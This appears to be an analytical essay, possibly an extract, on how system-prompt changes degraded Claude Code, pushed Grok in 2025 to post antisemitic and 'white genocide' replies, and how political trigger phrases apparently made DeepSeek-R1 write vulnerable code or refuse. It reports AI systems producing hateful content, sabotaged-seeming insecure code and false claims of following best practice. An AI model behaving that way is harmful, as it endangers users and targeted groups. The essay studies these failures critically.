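| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

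Anthropic lowered reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. The bug came from an attempt to make old sessions quicker to resume. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

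This was common for some heavy users, though Anthropic called it a corner case. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) mentions having 11 such sessions open and estimates spending more time in old sessions than in recent ones.

The length limits cannot explain any complaint from before 16 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* both mention a 3% drop in quality but omit that it appeared on only one evaluation. Anthropic did not publish comparable measurements for the three faults, so outsiders cannot rank them by harm. A less severe fault could do more harm simply by lasting longer. Suppose Claude Code handled a million tasks a day. If the length limits made an extra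 3% of tasks fail, they would cause 120,000 failures over four days, while a lower effort setting that made an extra 1% fail would cause 340,000 over 34 days.

### Why the length limits were hard to detect

The faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. It had fixed the other two faults by the time it added the length limits, but users who had been frustrated for weeks had little reason to suspect a new cause.

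The limits also took effect on 16 April, the same day Opus 4.7 was released, so anyone whose results got worse after that could reasonably have blamed the new model. Switching back to Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code would not have shown whether the model was the cause, because the limits applied there too. Companies that called the models directly with their own prompts were unaffected.

Anthropic says the limits hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The prompt contained many other instructions they could have interacted with. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, divided a 1,490-line version from February into 56 blocks and labelled 21 patterns of interference between them. For example, one block required the model to always use a to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code changes forbade it. Mason did not test whether these conflicts made the model's work worse. The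 56 blocks form 1,540 pairs, so testing every pair would be expensive, and testing all the larger combinations would not be feasible.

The prompt also varies between sessions. By June 2026, *Claude Code System Prompts*, an archive that the software company Piebald compiles from each release, contained 515 separate pieces of prompt text. Claude Code adds many of them only in certain environments or settings.

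Combined effects can mislead an engineer who tests one line at a time. Suppose a coding tool solves 70% of its tasks with either of two brevity instructions but only 67% with both. Each instruction looks harmless when tested in a prompt that lacks the other. Now suppose instead that either instruction alone lowers the score to 67%, as do both together. Removing only one from a prompt that contains both changes nothing, so ablating single lines makes both look harmless. Claude Code's prompt may well have had this kind of redundancy. *Claude Code Prompt Patcher* (roman01la, 2026) counted 15 to 20 places in the prompt with instructions to be minimal and only three or four with instructions to be thorough on 2 April, two weeks before the length limits were added.

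An evaluation can also miss a fault because it tests the wrong tasks or the wrong model. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) tested models that assign diagnosis codes to medical notes, with and without a single instruction about the sequencing of external causes. It measured the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses codes or adds wrong ones. Without the instruction, GPT-5.2's score on common codes fell from 0.32 to 0.09, while its scores on less common ones barely changed. Opus 4.6's scores changed by at most 0.03 in any group. The confidence intervals are wide, but someone who tested only Opus 4.6, or only rare codes, would have concluded that the instruction had no effect.

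In the Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one commenter asked why the later evaluation caught the problem when the earlier ones had missed it. Anthropic does not explain this in its account, so other companies cannot copy the test that worked.

### Whether the missing text was useful to the model

A plausible explanation is that the model uses the text between tool calls to work through the problem. If it writes that a test fails because the program converts a date twice, that sentence becomes part of the input for its next edit. A 25-word limit could remove some of these notes.

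Opus 4.7 can also think separately from its visible text. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* describes a feature called adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to think about each question. When it thinks very little, it may work things out only in the visible text. Anthropic reported no test of this hypothesis.

Experiments on other models give mixed support. *PRIOR* (2026) looked at training by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. After training, the runs that used tools contained more reasoning before each of the first three tool calls. This is a correlation, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the success.

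*Brief Is Better* (2026) directly varied the amount of reasoning in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had to call the right function. Accuracy was 44% with no reasoning, 64% with 32 tokens and 25% with 256 tokens. Since 32 tokens is roughly 25 words, Anthropic's limit would have allowed the best of the three amounts. But picking a function is a much smaller task than repairing a large program, and the result may not apply to a model like Opus 4.7.

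More text is not always useful in programming either. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that telling six open models to develop and compare several approaches multiplied their reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4, with no reliable gain in success. The experiment added to the models' normal amount of reasoning, so it is little evidence of what happens when that amount is cut.

The limits may also have done harm because the model took several instructions to be brief as a sign that it should do less work, and so opened fewer files or skipped a check. A test could separate the two explanations by removing the limits but deleting the model's text between tool calls before each new step. If the quality stayed high, later steps did not depend on that text. Testing the 25-word and 100-word limits separately would also help, but Anthropic published only the combined result.

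### Compensation and new release controls

On 23 April, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. How much this helped depended on timing. One Hacker News commenter, who had used only a quarter of a weekly allowance, hardly noticed the reset. Others asked for refunds for extra usage they had bought, but Anthropic's account does not mention refunds.

Anthropic also announced new controls on changes to the system prompt:

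- It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change, and continue the ablations.
- It will restrict instructions written for one model to that model.
- Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a soak period, in which they run for a while before full release, and then a gradual rollout to users.
- More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

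Restricting instructions to one model would have limited the damage in April. Anthropic wrote the length limits to address Opus 4.7's wordiness, but they also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Models also differ in how closely they follow such limits. In *OctoBench* (2026), the system prompt set a 300-word limit while the user asked for as much detail as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 kept to the limit half of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 a third of the time, and two MiniMax models never. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request for brevity shortened the answers of large models by 60% and those of small models by 15%. A limit that is harmless in one model because it is mostly ignored can therefore have a real effect in another.

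A gradual rollout addresses the problem of timing. If only half of Opus 4.7 users had received the length limits, the other half would have been a comparison group using the same model on the same days. But Anthropic promises gradual rollouts only for changes that could reduce the model's intelligence, so someone has to recognise that risk beforehand. In April, after weeks of clean results, a request for shorter text might not have qualified.

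Several commenters wanted Anthropic to announce every change to the system prompt. Anthropic has opened an account on X to explain product decisions, but it did not promise to announce each change. Piebald's archive partly meets this demand by publishing the new prompts within minutes of a release.

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions about verbosity remained after Anthropic had removed the length limits, and treats the claim as independent confirmation. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which do not come from those limits. Since roman01la had already counted many brevity instructions before 16 April, the more likely explanation is that Anthropic removed the new limits and left older lines in place. InfoQ reports no reply from Anthropic. The user also wrote a script to counter five bad habits at once and found that the output improved. InfoQ takes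 this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but without a controlled comparison, the improvement cannot be traced to a particular habit or instruction.

In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Anthropic reports that it later cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Its staff had found conflicting instructions in their own sessions, for example about whether to write comments in code. Before Anthropic shipped the length limits, its available evaluations had also shown no problems, though by July it had promised to test more broadly.

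According to The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*, the Claude Code team now deletes the whole prompt at each model release, watches where the model fails, and adds back only the lines that fix those failures. This can expose redundant instructions that removing lines one at a time would miss. But the method depends on someone noticing the failures, and a drop of a few percent is easy to overlook in daily use.

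### Reports from other companies in 2026

Other companies also use the system prompt to correct a model's habits. OpenAI's instructions for its coding tool Codex told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant (Willison, 2026). Like the length limits, this was a quick fix for a new model's quirk, but Willison does not report any harm from it.

The clearest incidents outside Anthropic caused by changed instructions involved xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. Two complaints about Google's coding tools in 2026 resemble the Claude Code case, but their causes are unknown. In *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a user on Google's developer forum reported that after an update the model ran out of output tokens on every substantial coding task. The fault disappeared when the user went back to the previous version, returned when they updated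 again, and disappeared when they went back once more. The model and the user's prompts hadn't changed, which suggests that the update caused the fault, but it could have done so by altering the system prompt, a token limit or some other part of the software. In *"Tool Specificity" spam bug*, users of Google's tool Antigravity complained that it repeated the same boilerplate text with every tool call and might be using up their credits. Google's staff could not reproduce the problem and asked for more details.

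## The Grok instruction changes of May and July 2025

When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok in 2025, anyone could see the results within hours, whereas no single user could have measured the damage done by the length limits in Claude Code. Users of the social network X can tag @grok in a post, often to ask whether a claim is true, and the bot replies in the same public thread.

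### Replies about South Africa in May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited Grok's system prompt to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the edit unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's code review, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. For several hours, Grok's replies to unrelated posts mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user asking whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate and receiving a reply that discussed attacks on white farmers without mentioning baseball. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

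xAI did not name the person responsible and gave few details of the wording. Grok showed one user a supposed copy of the new instruction, but chatbots often invent such text. In any case, the instruction affected far more than its own topic. It also preceded questions about baseball, and the model had to infer that it did not apply there.

In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that about 6 million Jews had died in the Holocaust. xAI did not at first clarify whether the unauthorised edit had caused this too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* points out that the prompts xAI published soon afterwards included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical", which is another possible source of the response.

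xAI restored the earlier prompt. It also promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### Two sets of instructions in July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Within three days, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". According to xAI, an update late on 7 July then restored some old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use.

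The worst posts came on 8 July. An account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok responded by linking Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and in another reply it recommended camps. It also embraced the name of "MechaHitler", a video game character. US lawmakers later wrote in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that the bot had repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour.

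Many reports treat the two sets of instructions as one.

| | Published line | Deprecated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What they asked for | Politically incorrect claims, if well substantiated | Matching a post's tone, replying like a human, not fearing to offend |
| Start | 6 or 7 July | 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time |
| End | 8 July | 8 July, when xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. |
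| Named as a cause by xAI | No | Yes |

### The mechanism xAI described

xAI published its explanation late on 11 July. In xAI's statement (2025), reposted in full as *Groks instructies*, the company blamed a change to an "upstream code path", a part of the software that prepares the bot's input, and said the fault was independent of the language model. The change appended about a dozen instructions to the input. Engineers noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and ran ablations to find the lines responsible. They named three:

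- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the post engaging and not repeat information already in it.

When a user tags Grok, its prompt includes posts from the thread. Normally it would respond to those posts, and might answer a hateful one with a correction or a refusal. The instruction about tone made the posts a pattern to follow. Grok would then add another football joke to a thread of football jokes, and another joke about Jewish surnames to a thread of those, with the line about offending people removing a reason to hold back. xAI said that the instructions made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. If Grok's reply then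 becomes part of the thread, it has an even more extreme tone to match at the next request.

An engineer who tested the instruction only on friendly threads would find nothing wrong. xAI's usual tests are broader and include running the bot's system prompt against the range of personas found on X, but xAI does not say whether the 7 July update went through them. Anthropic later promised release controls for edits to its system prompt. Those controls would also miss a fault like this unless the tests ran on the complete prompt, including any text that other code adds.

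### How well the explanation holds up

The deprecated instructions cannot fully explain the change in Grok's replies, because it began before they were added. By Sunday, 6 July, a day before the update, *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) had reported a reply that repeated an old conspiracy theory about Jewish control of film studios. In June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, according to eWeek. The published line might explain the change if xAI had added it by then. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a programmer who dated the new instructions to Monday, 7 July, but other accounts date them to Sunday.

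However, Grok's praise for Hitler appeared after the update. The published line was probably in force for most of 7 July, when users were complaining that Grok had tilted to the right. This timing supports xAI's account of how the problem escalated, but not its account of how the problem began. It does not show that the deprecated instructions alone would have caused the worst posts, because both sets of instructions were active at the time and xAI removed both on the same day.

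Two outside analysts doubted that the published line could have had such a large effect. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget that a change in training was a likelier cause (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*). In *No Grok No*, Mowshowitz (2025) was confident that adding the line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had that effect. Both commented before xAI revealed the deprecated instructions, so their doubts about the published line are compatible with xAI's explanation.

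Some evidence suggests that training played a role. In June, Musk had asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and on 8 July a post from Grok's account mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". However, xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, and Mowshowitz found no reports of similar behaviour in the private version of Grok. If the public and private versions used the same model, new training alone should have affected both. But the private version did not reply within extremist threads, so training could have made the model more likely to produce such text, and the threads and instructions could then have triggered it.

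Retrieved text may also have contributed. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz noted that two days before the worst posts, xAI had removed instructions for Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. A bot that takes a partisan source at face value can give a partisan answer without being instructed to. This is one possible explanation for the replies that came too early to have been caused by the deprecated instructions.

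Musk blamed users, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Some users were certainly trying to provoke it, and the question about a historical figure was leading. People also share the most shocking replies, and messages to Grok can contain instructions that are invisible in a screenshot. Still, Messing did not think provocation explained all the posts, and some appeared without a clear prompt from a user, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. Provocation is also part of xAI's explanation, since a bot told to match a thread's tone is easier to provoke.

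The New York Times ran the closest thing to an outside experiment. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters ran 41 political questions through xAI's programming interface, using system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, prompt changes had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, though answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. A business version without these prompts was more neutral. The published instructions could therefore shift Grok's politics by themselves. But the experiment used survey questions rather than extremist threads, so it does not test xAI's account of 8 July.

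A direct test would rerun each of that day's threads several times under four conditions: with the complete prompt, without the published line, without the deprecated instructions, and without either. It would also include any earlier version of the model. Only xAI has everything needed to run this test. xAI says it simulated the threads that had triggered the posts, but its statement does not include the rates of hateful replies with and without each line. Outsiders cannot tell whether one of the three lines was enough to produce such replies, whether the lines did so only in combination, or how much the published line contributed.

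### A short edit that asked for different behaviour

The three lines that xAI blamed total 55 words, and the published line is even shorter, but both changes altered what Grok was told to do. Replacing "reflect the tone of the post" with "match the tone of the post" would preserve the meaning, so any large change in the replies would be a fault. Adding the instruction is a new request, so the replies should change.

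The Grok incidents therefore show that a short instruction can have effects far beyond what its author expected. They are not evidence of prompt sensitivity as researchers measure it with typos and paraphrases. The two problems need different tests. To test a rewording, an engineer can compare outputs and count every changed answer as an error. A new instruction is meant to change some outputs, so someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. The tester also has to try inputs the author did not have in mind, such as a question about baseball or a thread full of slurs.

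### Consequences for xAI

xAI kept the bot's replies disabled or limited to images for a time and deleted some of the posts, though others stayed online. It had taken at least three hours to disable the bot after noticing the bad replies.

Several governments reacted, but not all to the same posts. On 9 July, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, about 50 posts by one expert's count. It did so over insults to the country's founder, its president and religious values, not the praise of Hitler, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). That day, Poland asked the European Commission to investigate Grok's antisemitic posts under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to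 EU for offensive comments* (2025) also mentions insults to Polish politicians. The Commission asked X about the antisemitic posts, among other things, in September, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The Commission's formal investigation of January 2026 focuses on illegal content such as sexualised images, so the July posts do not fully explain it.

The effect on xAI's business is less clear. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the US government, had planned an agreement with xAI that fell through. Two sources told *Wired* they believed the posts were the reason, but the GSA said it had made no final decision (FedScoop, *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*). The GSA's safety team tried to reproduce the problem and find its cause, and in September the agency cleared Grok 4 and signed a deal (FedScoop, *xAI strikes GSA deal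 for Grok after weeks of speculation*, 2025). The price was 42 cents per agency, so the delay probably cost xAI little direct revenue. On 14 July, less than a week after disabling the bot, xAI had also announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, 2025).

X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced on 9 July that she was leaving. She did not connect her departure with Grok, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and the timing alone does not show that the two were linked.

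### Published prompts and the edits to Grok 4

xAI's promise in May to publish Grok's prompts helped outsiders examine Grok in July. The Verge reported on the new line about politically incorrect claims, a plausible cause of the worst posts, the day before they appeared, and the New York Times could later rerun old versions of the prompt. But Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people, which xAI held responsible, had never appeared in the published history.

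xAI also updated the public files by hand. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when xAI deploys it. This would remove the delay, but it would reveal text added by other code only if xAI published the complete prompt that the model receives. Even then, outsiders would not know how xAI had trained the model.

After the incident, xAI deleted the appended instructions, restructured the system, and added monitoring and checks before release. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims but required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The prompt also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer in a fixed format.

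Grok 4, a new model released on 9 July, soon needed further prompt edits. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison documented on 15 July that xAI had instructed the model to reason independently of Musk's and xAI's stated views and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI also told it to avoid searching the web or X for questions about its identity, and later added "even when asked". The surname problem shows that a bad instruction can have effects after its removal, because Grok's earlier posts had become web material that the next model retrieved.

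## Place names and group names that made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code

The new instructions for Claude Code and Grok were meant to change how they behaved, even if the people who wrote them did not foresee the results. The American security company CrowdStrike tested wording that gave the model no instruction. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports how often a coding model wrote vulnerable programs when its system prompt mentioned who the code was for.

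CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter version on its own so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

### The experiment

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. Every system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Most then added one or two phrases, one for the kind of organisation, such as "for a financial institution", and one for a place or group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China has banned.

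The published list has 12 general contexts and 9 places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each. These make 108 combinations, and 13 named organisations bring the total to 121. CrowdStrike sent each of the 50 tasks five times with each combination, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

An LLM judge scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

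CrowdStrike found that 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable without added words in the prompt, and 27.2% were vulnerable when the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 82 more vulnerable answers per thousand. The relative increase is 43% (8.2 / 19), which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

### Two insecure programs and a refusal

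CrowdStrike's first example is a PHP program that handles payment notifications from PayPal. R1 wrote a secure version when the prompt had no added words. When the prompt said the program was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, where anyone who can read the program can copy them, and used an unsafe method to extract user data. The program was also not valid PHP, though R1 wrote that it followed "PayPal's best practices". A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because if every answer had a 19% chance of being vulnerable regardless of the wording, about 15% of pairs would have a secure program without the added words and a vulnerable one with them.

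The second example comes from a follow-up test with several sensitive terms in one prompt. CrowdStrike asked R1 for an app where members of a local Uyghur community could sign up and an administrator could manage their accounts. R1 produced a working app with a sign-up form, a user database and an admin panel. But it left out authentication, the part that checks who a visitor is, so anyone could open the admin panel and see the users' data.

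CrowdStrike repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the apps, R1 stored passwords with weak hashing or none. Hashing scrambles a password so that a thief who steals the database cannot easily recover it. The same request for a football fan club produced milder flaws. The repeats and the fan club comparison make this example more convincing than the payment program, but CrowdStrike does not give the number of repeats or the flaw rates for the fan club.

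R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1's visible reasoning contained a detailed plan and pieces of code, but it then replied with a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because no outside filter was present. The refusal rate is far higher than chance could produce, so it is much stronger evidence of a political effect than the change in code quality. Refusals are also less dangerous than insecure code, because the user can see them and switch to another model.

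### Whether chance could explain the rise

The simplest test of the Tibet result assumes 250 answers in each condition, from 50 tasks and five repeats. CrowdStrike does not state the number, but 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250. The gap between the two rates is about 2.2 times the typical size of a chance gap (z ≈ 2.2). If the added words had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3% of such experiments (p ≈ 0.03).

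Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. But CrowdStrike had 120 conditions to compare with the one without added words. Even if none of the phrases mattered, about six would be expected to fall below that threshold by chance. A reader who saw only those six results would think those phrases had an effect.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05 / 120, or about 0.0004. The chance of one or more false alarms is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it stays at or below 5% for the whole set, even if the comparisons are not independent. The Tibet result does not pass. With 250 answers per condition, the vulnerable share would have to rise from 19% to about 33% to pass. A real effect of eight points would usually fail, so the Tibet effect could still be real even though this test does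 not establish it.

CrowdStrike's headline comparison also adds two details to the prompt at once, an industrial control system and Tibet. The *Washington Post* had published figures from the same research two months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that 22.8% of answers had flaws when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system, and 42.1% did when the system was for the Islamic State. If the 22.8% refers to prompts with no place or group, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points.

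| Comparison | Vulnerable answers | Gap in points | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added words, against control system in Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | 8.2 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Control system, against control system in Tibet | 22.8% and 27.2% | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Control system, against control system for Islamic State | 22.8% and 42.1% | 19.3 | 3.6 | 0.0003 |

R1 rejected 61% of requests for the Islamic State, so the last row is based on an assumed 97 remaining answers. That comparison is the only one in the table that passes the corrected threshold, and it does so narrowly. Most governments oppose the Islamic State, so the result is poor evidence of a specifically Chinese political bias.

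These calculations treat all 250 answers as independent, but five answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the 250 answers carry less information about coding in general than answers to 250 different tasks would. A paired test could take advantage of the fact that both conditions used the same tasks, but CrowdStrike's published figures are not detailed enough to run one.

### Results that CrowdStrike did not publish

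CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but does not publish the p-values or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked its most extreme results, since it gave a rate for an industrial control system in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts.

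CrowdStrike could answer much of this criticism with its own data. Each place or group appears with all 12 general contexts, so there are 3,000 prompts with Tibet and 3,000 matching prompts with no place. With that many answers, a gap of 4.4 points would give a z-score of about 3.9, which would remain significant even after correcting for 120 comparisons. Averaging over all contexts would also prevent selection of the most striking one.

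CrowdStrike tested Western models with the same phrases but published only how often they wrote insecure code without the phrases. The missing results matter because, if a Western model also wrote less secure code for a bank in Tibet, Chinese political training could hardly be the cause.

### Whether the judge could see the added words

CrowdStrike does not say whether it gave its judge the system prompt along with the code. If it did, the words "based in Tibet" could have changed the score without any change in the code. Hiding the system prompt would not fully solve the problem, because a program written for a Uyghur group may contain the group's name in its page titles.

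*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested language models as vulnerability detectors, varying the text around the same code. With neutral text, Llama 4 flagged 91% of the vulnerable C and C++ samples and also 91% of the safe ones. One positive framing lowered these rates to 54% and 57%. The framing made the model flag less code but barely changed its ability to tell safe code from vulnerable code.

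The check on 85 answers cannot rule out that the judge's mistakes depended on the added words. An accuracy of 91% means about eight mistakes. Mistakes that were equally common in every condition would tend to shrink a real gap, but mistakes that depended on the added words could create a false one. The check was too small to detect that pattern, since 85 answers spread over 121 combinations is less than one answer for each. CrowdStrike could have tested for this bias by giving the judge identical code with different system prompts.

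### Why political words might affect code

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It proposes that the insecure code was a side effect of training on political content. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. R1 could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could have affected its work on unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike relates this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour well outside that task.

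*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such side effects can depend on the prompt. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on data that included insecure code. The model seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave more harmful answers when the system prompt was about coding. This makes CrowdStrike's hypothesis more plausible but does not test it, because the experiment examined how training on insecure code affected answers to other questions, while CrowdStrike proposes that political training made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure.

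A *Washington Post* excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* mentions deliberate sabotage and uneven training data as other possible explanations. Code connected with Tibet may be rarer or worse than code written for American companies, and R1 may have imitated it. CrowdStrike's list has no control such as Bhutan, which is also rare in programming text but is not a sensitive topic in China. Including one would help to separate the explanations.

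### Attempts to repeat the result on R1

One attempt to reproduce the finding failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes running 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control. An LLM judge found no noticeable difference, and a judge that answered yes or no about one specific flaw didn't either. A separate test of 282 samples also found no noticeable difference using static analysis, in which a program scans code for known insecure patterns. In another set of programming problems, R1 refused only after the prompt described the customer as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

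This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per condition, the first test had only about a 28% chance of reaching a p-value below 0.05 even if the true rates were 19% and 27.2%. The tasks or the grading must also have been very different from CrowdStrike's, because about 85% of R1's answers counted as vulnerable without any added phrase, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz points out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment exactly.

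Results may also depend on which hosted version of R1 is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers on topics sensitive in China differed from those of a mostly Western set of models, but that the version on Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) used Amazon's service to test whether ordinary industry contexts, such as a hospital or a nuclear plant, changed the security of code. After a Bonferroni correction for eight industries, it found no significant effect across six models. However, R1 returned code for only 43% of the prompts, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about nine points or more for any one industry. The experiment does not contradict CrowdStrike's claim, because none of its prompts named a politically sensitive place or group.

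### Tests of later models

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested four later Chinese models and an American one, Claude Opus 4.6, with nearly the same sentence template as CrowdStrike. When the prompt mentioned a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20% or less, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 18%.

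These are relative changes in a score, so they do not show how many more programs were vulnerable. Booz Allen's prompts covered 27 phrases and five models, but the firm scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, largely because of refusals. The phrases included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but the firm did not publish separate vulnerability rates for them. Its main result differs from CrowdStrike's, since R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Booz Allen found no proof of intent, though it recommends banning Chinese models from US government work.

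In October 2026, Luria (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* that Luria's company, Hirundo, had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer named in the system prompt. Hirundo then ran ready-made attacks against the apps instead of using an LLM judge. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese contractor, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for neutral customers.

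A successful attack is better evidence than a judge's score, but this result also has a selection problem, because Hirundo chose the task for having shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a small trial. If the percentages include all 190 apps for each contractor, the gap between 70% and 59% has a p-value of about 0.025. That is above the 0.017 threshold that a Bonferroni correction would set for the three gaps Hirundo highlighted.

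Hirundo then trained the model to remove its political alignment, and the three gaps were no longer significant. This is the most direct test so far of the idea that political training affects code. But in another comparison, the modified model still had a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo sells this kind of modification, and nobody outside the company had replicated the test by 1 November.

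Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that telling newer Chinese models they were running at a US company generally made their political answers less favourable to China. Putting them inside coding-agent software usually had the same effect. Ozerov did not measure code security, but a model may behave differently inside a full coding product than it does with a one-sentence system prompt like CrowdStrike's.

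### What a company could have noticed

A company that used R1 with "based in Tibet" in its system prompt probably would not have noticed the problem in any one session. CrowdStrike stresses that its finding is a long-run average, and even at the higher rate about 73% of answers were not vulnerable. Invalid PHP fails as soon as someone runs it, and a refusal is obvious, but the Uyghur community app had a sign-up form and a working admin panel. A developer who checked only those features would have approved it.

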